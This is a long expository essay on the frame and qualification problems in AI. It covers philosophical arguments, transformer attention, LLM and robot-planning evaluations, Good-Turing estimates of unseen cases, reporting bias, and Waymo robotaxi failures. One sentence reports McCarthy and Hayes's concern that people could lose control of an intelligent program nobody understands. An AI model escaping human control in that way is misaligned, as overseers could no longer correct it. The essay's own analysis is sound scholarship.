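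Dreyfus thought the frame problem was a pseudoproblem produced by a mistaken picture of the mind. He argued that people do not have to add meaning to neutral data, because they are always in a situation they already know how to deal with. He blamed the problem on internal representations of every kind. Wheeler disagreed that every kind was to blame, citing a robot that steered towards a light while avoiding obstacles. For each movement, it built a temporary map that showed obstacles only as directions to avoid, without recording their shapes or absolute positions. The map was a representation, but the robot needed no further rule to determine what the map was for.

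The cricket's mechanism works for one purpose. Wheeler distinguished acting well within a context from coping with an unlimited range of new ones, and conceded that a collection of such mechanisms might never do the second. Dreyfus similarly criticised robots designed along these lines for responding only to fixed features of their surroundings. To handle new contexts, Wheeler suggested a system whose parts continually change one another's behaviour. Experimenters had evolved small controllers of this type for simple homing and discrimination tasks, but he acknowledged that the evidence was far from decisive.

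According to Wheeler, most AI researchers avoided the problem by working in closed worlds with few contexts, where a designer could identify everything that might be relevant. MYCIN's narrow field was one such world.

### A workspace shared by specialists

Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that the brain avoids the problem through its architecture. They drew on Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run in parallel and share a workspace. The processes compete to put information into the workspace, which then broadcasts the winning item to all of them. Their responses compete in turn, so the contents of the workspace change step by step.

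A robot with this design would not need to search a list of implications. When the plan "pull the wagon" reached the workspace, a specialist that kept track of the bomb could respond that the bomb would move too. Specialists concerned with the colour of the walls would not respond. Thielscher similarly suggested a parallel architecture for the rule about potatoes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the proposal as spreading the job of determining relevance across the specialists, with no central process in charge. This is a good answer to the problem of how much computation the job takes. It also lets the system connect distant facts, since the price of copper could lead it to cable thieves, and cable thieves could lead it to the telephone. But while the architecture allows for good judgements of relevance, it does not explain what makes them good. Each specialist must still respond to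 the right broadcasts, and the competition must favour the response about the bomb over one about noisy wheels.

### Which arguments could apply to a neural network

The arguments differ in what they assume about how a system works:

| Argument | What it assumes | What it could apply to |
|---|---|---|
| R1D1 and R2D1 run out of time | The system derives implications from stored sentences one at a time | Systems that reason from explicit sentences |
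| Axioms about relevance only add theorems | The system draws conclusions by classical deduction | Systems that reason from explicit sentences |
| Form does not reveal relevance | Rules apply to the form of separate symbols | Classical computation |
| Regress of contexts | Every stored item needs a further rule to give it relevance | Systems built from context-neutral items, usually sentences and rules |
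| Any fact may matter | Time and computing power are limited | Any computation |
| Hamlet's problem | The system cannot check that it has considered everything | Any computation |
| Fridgeons and grue | The same evidence fits many sets of concepts | Any system that generalises |

Only the last three could apply to a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training and which need not store sentences or rules. Fodor's full argument does not apply to such networks, because its third premise is about classical computation. But his observation that any fact may matter still applies, since a network also has to let the right facts affect its output within a limited amount of computation. According to the encyclopedia, several philosophers, including Samuels, have argued that the frame problem arises for neural networks too.

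Goodman's puzzle applies most directly. If every emerald in the training data was observed before midnight, the data fit "green" and "grue" equally well. The network's prediction that emeralds will be green tomorrow must therefore come partly from its design and the way its builders trained it.

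## The case that learned models dissolve the problems

Some of the philosophers' arguments carry over to neural networks, but the original problems may not. A network that learns from examples stores no frame axioms or list of preconditions. Some people conclude that the frame and qualification problems no longer arise for learned models, others that they reappear as gaps in the training data, and others that they persist inside the model, where nobody can inspect them.

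The claims predict different mistakes. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a rowing trip for tomorrow and mentions that the wooden boat has been in a barn all summer. Wood shrinks as it dries, so the boat will probably leak. "The boat must be watertight" is an unstated condition, a requirement that the user doesn't mention but any workable answer must meet.

If the dissolve claim is right, the model will catch unstated conditions, including this one, about as often as it correctly answers other questions of the same difficulty. If the relocate claim is right, the model will fail where its data has gaps. It will warn the user about dried-out boats if people have often written about them, but miss an equally serious danger that they seldom mention. If the hide claim is right, the model may correctly explain why dry boats leak when asked, but still plan the trip without a warning. One good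 answer about one boat is compatible with all three claims. The relocate and hide claims can both be true of the same model, but each contradicts the dissolve claim.

### Predicting the next word

The debate is now mostly about large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain how they work. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then computes the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

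P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

To write an answer, the model picks a probable token, adds it to the text, and repeats. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, often trillions of words, and adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its responses.

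Nobody has to tell a language model that rowing boats need oars. It learns which continuations fit which contexts, and a new sentence changes the context. "They reached the far bank" may be a likely continuation of a story about a rowing boat, but an unlikely one once the story includes "the boat was leaking badly". This is non-monotonic reasoning without default rules or abnormality predicates. The new information is also added in English, which is close to what McCarthy wanted from elaboration tolerance.

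The method also answers part of McCarthy's objection that people picture the river before they have any set of possible outcomes to assign probabilities to. For a language model, the outcomes are strings of tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, including sentences about sea monsters, half-supported blocks and events that nobody has thought of yet. The model gives each string some probability, even if no designer considered what it describes. However, these are probabilities of text, and they can overstate the chance of meeting a sea monster on a real river because stories mention sea monsters so often.

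### How attention computes relevance

Most language models are transformers, networks whose central operation is attention. Attention determines how much each earlier token affects the processing of the current one. Suppose a model has read "The green boat leaks. Can they row across?" and is processing the word "across". In outline, it takes these steps:

1. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. At first, the vector for "boat" is the same in every text.
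2. It multiplies each vector by three tables of learned weights to get three new vectors. Roughly speaking, a token's query represents the information that would be useful at that point, its key represents the kind of information the token offers, and its value is the information itself.
3. It compares the query for "across" with the key of each token so far. To do this, it multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides by a constant. A high score means a good match.
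4. It turns the scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1. The weight of token j is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens, where sⱼ is its score. This is the softmax function.
5. It multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to update the vector for "across".

This example uses only three of the earlier words, with invented scores of 0 for "green", 1 for "boat" and 3 for "leaks". The exponentials are about 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so the weights are 4.2%, 11.4% and 84.4%, and "leaks" has by far the most influence. If the question had been "What colour is it?", the query would have been different, and the scores might have been 3 for "green", 1 for "boat" and 0 for "leaks", which would give "green" the 84.4%. The model computes the relevance of each word afresh every time, without a stored rule that colour matters when describing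 a boat and doesn't matter when crossing a river.

A transformer computes attention many times in parallel, in separate heads that can track different relationships, and repeats the process through many layers. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". The vectors depend more on their context with each layer, so the vector for a leaking boat becomes different from the vector for a sound one.

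### Does attention stop the regress?

Dreyfus argued that a program needs a rule to recognise each context, and a wider context to apply the rule. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) writes that transformers "appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified", because attention can pick out what is relevant without an endless series of rules about contexts.

This seems right. In Wheeler's version of the regress, each neutral item needs a further rule to give it relevance. An attention score needs no further rule, because it directly sets how much one token affects another. In this respect, a transformer is more like Wheeler's cricket, on which irrelevant sounds have no effect, than like Dennett's robot R2D1, which had to derive each irrelevant implication before labelling it irrelevant. Attention also works for more than one purpose, unlike the cricket's mechanism.

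The transformer has to score every earlier token, including the irrelevant ones, but computing the scores takes little time. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 scores for each head, and a million tokens require about 500 billion. The chips that run neural networks perform hundreds of trillions of operations per second, so they could compute one head's scores for a million tokens in about a second.

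Shakeri does not think this refutes Dreyfus, whose deeper objection was that nothing matters to a computer. On this view, a transformer calculates relevance without caring about anything. It may be 60% confident in one interpretation and 40% in another, but it cannot recognise that some situations call for a commitment. Shakeri still grants that the engineering works and presents the argument as an interpretation of the technology. The argument gives little reason to expect brittleness of the kind McCarthy described, since a system that doesn't care whether people drown could still warn them about a leak.

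A more practical limit is that attention only weighs tokens that are in the text. If the user mentions the barn and the summer but no leak, the model has no "leak" token to attend to. Attention may give "barn" and "summer" a high weight, but the rest of the network has to infer a leak from them, using what it learned in training. Attention is therefore a good answer to how a system selects from the facts it has been given, but the qualification problem is mostly about facts that nobody has given it.

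### The 1969 verdict on sequence prediction

McCarthy and Hayes rejected an early approach similar to language modeling. Some researchers in the 1960s took intelligence to be the ability to predict how a sequence will continue, and wrote programs that extrapolated sequences formed by simple laws. McCarthy and Hayes judged this approach "metaphysically adequate but epistemologically inadequate". They meant that treating the world as a sequence would not contradict the facts, since a person's experience could be a sequence of events, but that people could not in practice use such a sequence to express what they actually know.

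One of McCarthy and Hayes's objections to sequence extrapolation was that a program would first have to encode experience as a sequence, which they thought was harder than anything the extrapolators were prepared to attempt. For text, human writers had already done the encoding. McCarthy and Hayes considered ordinary language "obviously adequate" for the facts people use it to tell each other. Their example of something it could not express was how to recognise a particular face. Networks have since learned to encode images, so this part of the task also turned out to be learnable.

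They also objected that knowledge divides into many aspects that interact only weakly, whereas a sequence mixes them all together. Training seems to restore some of these divisions. Millière and Buckner describe research that found small parts of language models, called circuits, that make verbs agree with their subjects. In another study, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal state, and the model got worse at agreement.

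Their other objection was that knowledge doesn't let people predict exact experiences. Someone who correctly predicts the course of a football game predicts that one team is getting tired and should start to fumble, not the play of light and shadow or every movement of the crowd. This is less of a problem for a language model, because it produces probabilities and because a written report of a game is already about tired players and fumbles.

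McCarthy and Hayes were probably right about the programs of their time, but their reasons have little force against models that learn from text. They also came close to the idea of a language model. Their "normally" operator was part of what they called a formal literature, in which the sentences so far determine which sentences may come next. Their rules either allowed a sentence or did not, whereas a language model gives it a probability.

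The same paper contains an early hint of the claim that learned models dissolve the problems. McCarthy and Hayes thought that simulating natural selection among computer programs might produce artificial intelligence without anyone understanding it or solving the philosophical problems. They considered this dangerous, because people might lose control of an intelligent program if nobody knew how it worked. Training a network differs from natural selection, but it too can produce abilities that nobody knows how to write down.

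Millière and Buckner reject the argument, still made by some sceptics, that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. They call it the "redescription fallacy" because it treats the training task as a complete description of what the system does. But they also report that models' success is often brittle, and that superficial changes in the wording of a task can make performance collapse. This is evidence against the claim that learned models dissolve the problems, since rewording a request does not change which facts are relevant to it.

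Sceptics explain the brittleness by saying that models mostly interpolate, so they do well on cases similar to their training examples and badly on others. A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), by a co-author of Millière's, points to a difficulty, which is that models can also learn new patterns from the text they are processing. The comment cites circuits called induction heads. Roughly, if one made-up word follows another early in a text, an induction head makes the second word more probable when the first appears again, even if neither word occurred in the training data. This shows that some of what a model treats as relevant comes from the present situation, though copying a pattern is much easier than foreseeing a leak.

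### The earlier claim for neural networks

The claim that learned models dissolve these problems predates the transformer. In the 1980s and 1990s, supporters of connectionism, the view that the mind works like a neural network, held that networks could easily handle the frame problem, which classical programs had failed to solve. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, took this claim seriously but rejected it. They used "frame problem" in the philosophers' sense, which concerns the human ability to see the relevant consequences of an event.

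Some researchers focused on intrinsic representations, whose structure makes some effects of a change follow automatically. A map with pins in it is a simple example. Moving one pin changes its distance from every other pin without any calculation, and the other pins stay where they are. A map therefore needs neither frame axioms nor rules for these indirect effects. Neural networks looked promising because they spread each piece of information over many units, and the resulting pattern might have a useful structure of its own.

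Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that these patterns could hold large amounts of information with a complex structure. Small models seemed to represent some structure, but it was questionable whether they could scale to a realistic size. They concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for connectionism than for classical cognitive science.

Later results have weakened the doubt about scale. Language models now answer questions on virtually any topic, and Millière and Buckner report that their predictions are sensitive to abstract grammatical structure. Models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb could still make the two agree when many words separated them. But grammar is only one kind of structure, and a network that represents a sentence correctly may still fail to infer the consequences of what the sentence describes. The 1998 argument is therefore weak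 as a prediction about what networks could represent, and how well they select what matters is still an open question.

### Testing 13 models on a trip to the library

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tried to test directly whether models can select relevant facts. Oka asked 13 models to act as a city guide and gave them ten facts about the city. The facts included a broken-down car in the street, mimosa flowering in a park, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and an inspection that was delaying the trains. The models had to suggest a route to the library and explain which facts affected the route and which they could ignore.

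The prompt then added that the path near the café was closed and that the user wanted to take a train to a museum after the library. The museum trip was a clever addition because it made the train delay matter, when it had hardly mattered for getting to the library. A model that had dismissed the delay now had to take it into account.

Oka ran the test five times on each model, without giving examples of good answers. Each answer could earn up to ten points on each of six criteria, including the selection of relevant information, logical consistency and adaptability, for a maximum of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Nine small open models, none with more than about four billion weights, averaged between 0 and 28. Oka concluded that some models may be acquiring the capacities the problem requires.

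The scores are doubtful. GPT-4o was the only judge, and it was also one of the models being scored. Oka hid the models' names from it but did not compare its scores with those of human judges, and acknowledges this as a limitation. One of the six criteria was "comprehensive route optimization", but the prompt contains no map, so nobody can tell which route is best. A fluent answer with a sensible table could score well without being correct.

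More seriously, the task leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Dennett's robots had to find the relevant facts among all the facts they had, and nobody had told R1 to consider the bomb. Oka's models were given ten candidates and told to sort them. The building that might collapse is on the list, so the model doesn't have to generate it. Good results therefore show that some models can filter a short list and revise their choices. Learned models would need that ability to dissolve the problems, but having it falls well short of proving that they do.

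Newer models would probably score higher, but o3 already earned 89% of the points, so there is little room for improvement. A more informative test would leave the important condition out of the prompt and include versions of the task in which that condition doesn't apply.

### Acting without a complete list

Another argument that learned models dissolve the problems doesn't require a model to foresee every difficulty. An agent may not need a complete list of preconditions if it observes the results of its actions, notices when something has gone wrong and makes a new plan. In Thielscher's example, a driver ignores the possibility of a potato in the tail pipe and considers it only when the engine fails to start.

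Latapie (2025), in *Common Sense Is All You Need*, argues for AI systems that start with little prior knowledge and learn by interacting with their surroundings, so that they can adapt to situations nobody prepared them for, such as by changing course when the usual route is blocked. This is an argument about what AI could become, since Latapie holds that current systems lack the common sense that all animals have.

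The argument is attractive because a robot can sometimes recover from a failure by trying again, without knowing what went wrong. Suppose its actions fail one time in ten, for reasons that nobody listed. If the failures are independent and harmless, and the robot notices all of them, it will fail three times in a row in only one task in a thousand. But many disqualifiers persist. A blocked tail pipe, for example, will prevent the car from starting on every attempt, so the robot must work out what else to try.

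### A robot that checks its guesses

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues built a system that does this for household robots (*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, 2026). For example, someone asks the robot for a heated chicken burger, but the robot has no information about where the burger is, whether it contains chicken or what the microwave's buttons do.

The robot starts with an incomplete description of the house and its own actions. A language model compares this description with the goal and proposes hypotheses to fill the gaps, such as that there is a plate in the fridge. Each hypothesis normally comes with a condition for checking it. To check for the plate, the robot must be at the fridge and the fridge must be open. A second hypothesis, that the plate is orange, depends on the first, and the robot can check it only while holding the plate.

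A conventional planning program then looks for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal if the hypotheses were true. It heavily penalizes any action that relies on an unchecked hypothesis, so it usually schedules the check first. If the check fails, the system records the result, the language model proposes something else, and the planner starts again.

In one test, a real robot had to bring a drink without sugar. It guessed there was one in the fridge, picked up a drink, found it was the wrong kind and went to look on the kitchen island. In another test, it pressed a light switch, went to the living room, found the light still on and tried a second switch. A different robot guessed that a microwave button added ten seconds, saw that it added five, and used the correct figure to set the timer to 40 seconds.

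Xiao and colleagues compared planners that kept only the initial description, planners that treated the language model's guesses as facts, and planners that treated them as uncertain. In a simulated blocks world with machines of unknown function, planners without guesses consistently failed. Treating the guesses as uncertain worked best there and improved results in simulated homes and on a real robot. The robot comparison covered only five tasks, with three trials of each.

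These results are good evidence that checking and replanning can make up for an incomplete description, but weaker evidence that a learned model dissolves the problems by itself. The planner uses hand-written or automatically extracted action descriptions, with preconditions and effects much like those of STRIPS, so by convention it treats anything an action's description doesn't mention as unchanged. The example Xiao and colleagues give for picking up an object requires only that the robot's hand is empty and that the robot and the object are in the same place. These conditions can all hold when the object is too slippery to pick up or is stuck to the table.

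The experiments did not test what happens then. The researchers assumed the robot could carry out its basic actions reliably. When an action failed at random, they had the robot retry it until it worked, and when the robot dropped something, they put things right by hand. This was a reasonable way to isolate the planning, but it removed many of the disqualifiers McCarthy had in mind.

### Keeping track of what is uncertain

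An agent that observes the world also has to draw the right conclusions from what it sees. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue that language models do this unreliably when observations are ambiguous. A typical agent works from a growing text log of its actions and observations. Chattopadhayay and Halder say such agents often commit too early and may act differently on two logs that support the same conclusion but differ in wording or order.

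One of their tests was the Tiger task, in which a tiger is behind one of two closed doors. On each turn, the agent can listen or open a door. In the usual version, the agent loses one point each time it listens, and listening correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door.

After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with a probability of 85%. An agent that then opens the right-hand door will usually be right about the tiger, but it will lose an average of 6.5 points (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, and opening the right-hand door then gains an average of about 6.7 points.

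Chattopadhayay and Halder moved this calculation into a separate program. The program updates the probabilities after each observation and gives the language model only the current figures, without the log. This improved the agent's results and made its decisions more consistent.

To achieve this improvement, the program needs a complete list of the possible hidden states and a description of how each action changes them. For example, somebody has to specify that listening leaves the tiger where it is, which is a frame axiom in numerical form. The program also cannot represent a state that is not on its list. If the tiger had left through a window, the program would still divide 100% of the probability between two locations, both of them wrong.

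### Where replanning stops helping

Trial and error works only if the agent survives its errors. Discovering a leak in the boat is much more useful at the bank than in the middle of the river. If the robot that fails one time in ten can't undo a failure, retrying doesn't reduce the 10% chance of a bad outcome. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their system may be too optimistic where risk matters. Its planner considers only the case in which each hypothesis is true, and it represents hypotheses as true, false or unknown, with no degrees of confidence.

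Some failures also go unnoticed. If the robot wrongly believes that an ordinary drink is sugar-free and never checks, it can complete every step of its plan and still deliver the wrong drink. Xiao and colleagues call these "silent failures", and their method requires goals that the robot can verify with its own sensors. Even occasional unnoticed failures limit the benefit of retrying. If the robot that fails one time in ten overlooks a fifth of its failures, about 2% of its tasks will end in a failure that it mistakes for a success, however many attempts it is allowed.

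The agent must also know what to check. One of the robot's tasks was to throw away a bowl with a blue floral pattern. It rejected one bowl, confirmed the pattern on another and put that one in the bin. The pattern was mentioned in the instruction, and the system relies on instructions to identify the concepts it lacks. Nothing in the instruction would lead it to check whether someone had left their keys in the bowl.

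Checks can go wrong in the same way as other actions. If a robot checks a light switch by pressing it and the bulb has burnt out, the robot will reject the correct switch unless it also tests the bulb. It could add that test to its plan, but the test would work only under certain conditions, and nobody could list all of those either.

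## The case that learning moves the problems into the training data

Someone who trains a network doesn't have to list everything that can spoil an action, but the training examples must include those things, or cases similar enough for the network to generalize to them. The argument is that this only moves the designer's problem into the training data, because nobody can finish collecting the necessary examples, just as nobody could finish listing the exceptions.

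A sample of cases does have one advantage over a list, which is that statisticians can estimate how much it leaves out.

### The chance of meeting something new

Suppose a company has sorted its records of 10,000 incidents involving its driverless cars into kinds, such as a fallen tree or a loose dog. Some kinds occur hundreds of times, but 300 occur only once. If we remove one record at random, there is a 3% chance that it is one of those 300 and that its kind is therefore missing from the other 9,999. The next incident is in much the same position as the record we removed, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is also about 3%.

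This is the Good-Turing estimate. If n is the number of cases and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then:

P(the next case is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) reports that Turing had a simple justification, which Good later forgot. A short calculation shows why the method works. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all kinds. The expected chance of a new kind after n cases is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. The two sums are nearly equal because their terms differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ, which is close to 1 for rare kinds, and common kinds add almost nothing to either sum.

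The estimate gives the total probability of the missing kinds without identifying any of them. A company that has 1,000 incidents a week should expect about 30 in the first week to be of kinds missing from its records, but it can't tell which kinds to prepare for. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones, because their record of what they have observed looks complete.

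How quickly more data helps depends on how common the different kinds of case are. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is 37% after 10,000 cases and less than 0.01% after 100,000. If there are instead a million kinds, and the i-th most common has a probability proportional to 1/i, the chance is about 47% after 10,000 cases, 31% after 100,000 and 15% after a million. It falls more slowly because the rare kinds together make up a substantial share of cases, as they did with the finite list of exceptions.

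### Who decides what counts as a kind

These figures depend on how finely one sorts the incidents into kinds. If all incidents count as one kind, no incident after the first is new. If every detail matters, each incident is unique, f₁ equals n, and the estimate is 100%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied the idea to machine learning by estimating how often a system will meet situations with too few examples in its data. They began with 14 activities recorded by motion sensors worn on the body. When they split these into 78 situations by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, a larger share of the data fell into situations with few examples. With still finer categories, about 95% of the data fell into situations with fewer than five examples each. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and took the agreement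 as a sign that the method is general. A simpler explanation is that dividing a small sample into many categories leaves few examples in most of them, whatever the subject.

The estimate is therefore useful only if the categories reflect differences that matter to the task. Goodman raised this problem of choosing concepts with "grue", and a person usually has to solve it. Builders of data sets for driverless cars do so by writing definitions. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes a collection of unusual driving scenes that an AI model selected from driving logs. The model's instructions listed scenario types, including road-surface hazards such as potholes, sinkholes, flooding, ice, mud and oil. People therefore still have to list exceptions, but as things to collect. Omissions matter less here than in a list of preconditions, because the model also had to note unusual elements and judge how rare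 each scene was, so it might still select a hazard that wasn't listed.

In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) describe a "prediction frame problem", which also centres on categories. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and it can give one token a probability only by taking all the others into account. Nunes and Antunes ask how a machine could make predictions without considering every category it uses, let alone every category anyone could conceive. They compare this with the original frame problem and suggest looking for training methods that would avoid computing the full set of probabilities, much as the "sleeping dog" strategy avoids examining unaffected data.

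The comparison is reasonable, but the problem Nunes and Antunes describe, a fixed set of outputs, is different from a shortage of examples. It also does little to explain why language models are brittle, since they can compute 100,000 probabilities quickly and spell an unfamiliar word from smaller tokens. A fixed set of outputs does more harm in a network that sorts objects into, for example, 20 classes. If its probabilities must add up to 1, the network will divide them among those classes even when the object belongs to none of them. Nunes and Antunes also point out that developers usually freeze a model's weights after training, so the model does not adapt as the world changes.

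### When the cases come from a new source

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the sample. If the 10,000 incidents all happened on city streets, the 3% figure doesn't apply to freeways. The source can change when a company extends its service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began offering freeway rides to the public in three areas in November 2025, according to Fox News. The source can also change while the service stays the same, such as when a city introduces a new kind of road sign.

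The estimate also assumes that cases arrive independently. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how much this assumption can matter.

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared for this. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But as the outage continued, requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stood in the road waiting for a reply. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

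City officials later cited Waymo's count of 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants and that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stalled more than once. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, recorded at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. It also reported that robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

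A simple calculation shows how such a queue can form. Suppose all 70 assistants are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can answer 70 a minute. On an ordinary day, 800 cars that each ask once every 100 minutes produce 8 requests a minute, and nobody waits. If each car instead asks after every five minutes of driving, the system settles with only 350 cars moving, because 350 moving cars already produce the 70 requests a minute that the assistants can answer. The other 450 are stopped for more than six minutes at a time.

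So the cars had a response to a dark traffic light. The condition that failed was that somebody must be free to answer when a car asks for help, and one substation fire made hundreds of cars ask at once. A record of dark junctions collected one at a time on ordinary days could contain thousands of examples and still not include hundreds of simultaneous requests. After robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, raised a related concern that the approach to automated driving might treat each vehicle as independent when they form part of a larger system.

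Wang quotes a Waymo director as saying that the company can now tell the fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This fix should prevent the same failure, but another event that makes hundreds of cars ask for help at once could still overload the staff, unless Waymo has enough of them or the cars can manage without an answer.

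### What people leave out

Language models learn mostly from text, and even a large amount of text is a distorted sample of the world. People rarely write that someone is breathing, because everyone knows it, and "people murder" is a more common phrase in text than "people breathe". The difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them is called reporting bias, a term that *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) traces to a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme.

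Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, measured the bias in captions used to train models that process both images and text. They searched the captions for words that express position, number, negation or time, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words really described the picture. In LAION-2B, a collection of captions from the web, they estimated the following shares:

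| What the caption expresses | Share of captions |
|---|---|
| Where one thing is in relation to another | 0.1% |
| That something is absent or not the case | 0.1% |
| What happens before or after | 0.2% |
| How many things there are | 1.7% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from a standard data set, two captions contained a negation and two referred to an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for such information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. People could easily supply this information but had seen no reason to mention it.

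Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that larger models and more data of the same kind didn't improve results on tests of position or time. Their title is too sweeping if it refers to all models. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored about 97% on both tests, though only 65% on negation. Its training data are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or better data made the difference.

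Asking for one type of information did not produce the others, which is the most telling result for the claim that learning moves the problems into the training data. Instructions that requested numbers and positions brought in more of both, but hardly any captions about time. Somebody therefore has to know what is missing before asking for it, and McCarthy's designer had the same difficulty with the boat. Kamath and colleagues write that researchers overcame the earlier bias in text by building large collections of common-sense statements, which was also Cyc's remedy.

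These percentages come from captions, so they can't be carried over to the unstated conditions of a plan such as a rowing trip. Reporting bias probably affects the frame problem and the qualification problem differently. People rarely write down what an action leaves unchanged, such as that a telephone stayed on the table while they looked up a number. But they do write about disqualifiers, especially dramatic ones; newspapers report boats that sink, for example. The disqualifiers most likely to be missing from the training data are the dull ones that everyone in a trade knows and avoids without comment.

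### Why an unseen case may still be covered

A model can combine things it has learned separately, so the claim that learning moves the problems into the training data is wrong if it implies that every gap in the data is a gap in what the model can do. A model may never have read about a wooden boat that spent the summer in a barn, but if it has learned that wood shrinks as it dries and that boats with gaps between their planks let in water, it has what it needs to predict that the boat will leak.

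Neural networks are well suited to generalizing from examples. Nunes and Antunes describe an early neural language model that gave a high probability to a new sentence if its words were similar to those in a training sentence. After training on "the dinghy leaks", such a model also gives a high probability to "the canoe leaks", so each training sentence improves its predictions for a great many others.

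This can make the Good-Turing estimate far too pessimistic. Suppose a driving situation consists of one of 20 vehicles, one of 20 kinds of weather and one of 20 road layouts, all equally common and independent. There are 8,000 combinations. After 1,000 cases, the chance that the next combination is new is about 88%, even though the model has seen each vehicle, each kind of weather and each layout about 50 times. If it can combine them correctly, it will handle most of those new cases. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) says that nobody can anticipate all the rare cases on the road, but that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even if it never came up during development.

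Pal and colleagues give a formula that separates the two questions. If B is the probability of a case with too few examples, then:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on familiar cases + B × accuracy on unfamiliar cases

Suppose B, the share of cases that are unfamiliar, is 3%, and the model is right in 99% of familiar cases. If it is also right in 90% of unfamiliar cases, its overall error rate is about 1.3%. If it is right in only 20% of them, the error rate is about 3.4%, and most of its errors come from unfamiliar cases. The Good-Turing estimate gives B, but only a test on new cases can measure the model's accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

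How well a model combines its knowledge depends on what it has to combine. Kamath and colleagues note that colours are easy because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour. "Before" is much harder, since the moments before a game look nothing like the moments before an exam. Disqualifiers are often hard too, because they arise from the way ordinary things affect one another. A dry summer and a wooden boat are each harmless alone, and each car's cautious request in San Francisco was sensible by itself. Generalisation is therefore a strong reply to anyone who simply counts unseen cases, but a weaker one where familiar parts interact in ways that are absent from the training data.

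### Telling missing data from unused data

When a model fails in an unusual situation, the training data may have lacked something, or the model may have had the information it needed and not acted on it. Three of Waymo's safety recalls show how hard it can be to tell which from outside. Robotaxis also rely on maps, engineered rules and remote staff, so a failure may not come from a learned model at all.

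The first looks like a failure to use information. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at a lower speed. More pictures of floods would not obviously have helped, since the car had already recognised this one, but its data could still have lacked examples of the right response on a fast road. As an interim repair, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, which avoided the problem by limiting the conditions the cars had to handle.

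The evidence is better in the case of school buses, which drivers must not pass while the red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus, then drove on because their software classified them as blocking it or another priority vehicle. This began only with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what others would do, so a general lack of data about school buses is an unlikely cause. Waymo changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying put. The priority given to moving may not have been the whole cause, because The Machine Record reports that the regulator opened a query in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, and that most of the reported incidents came after the repair.

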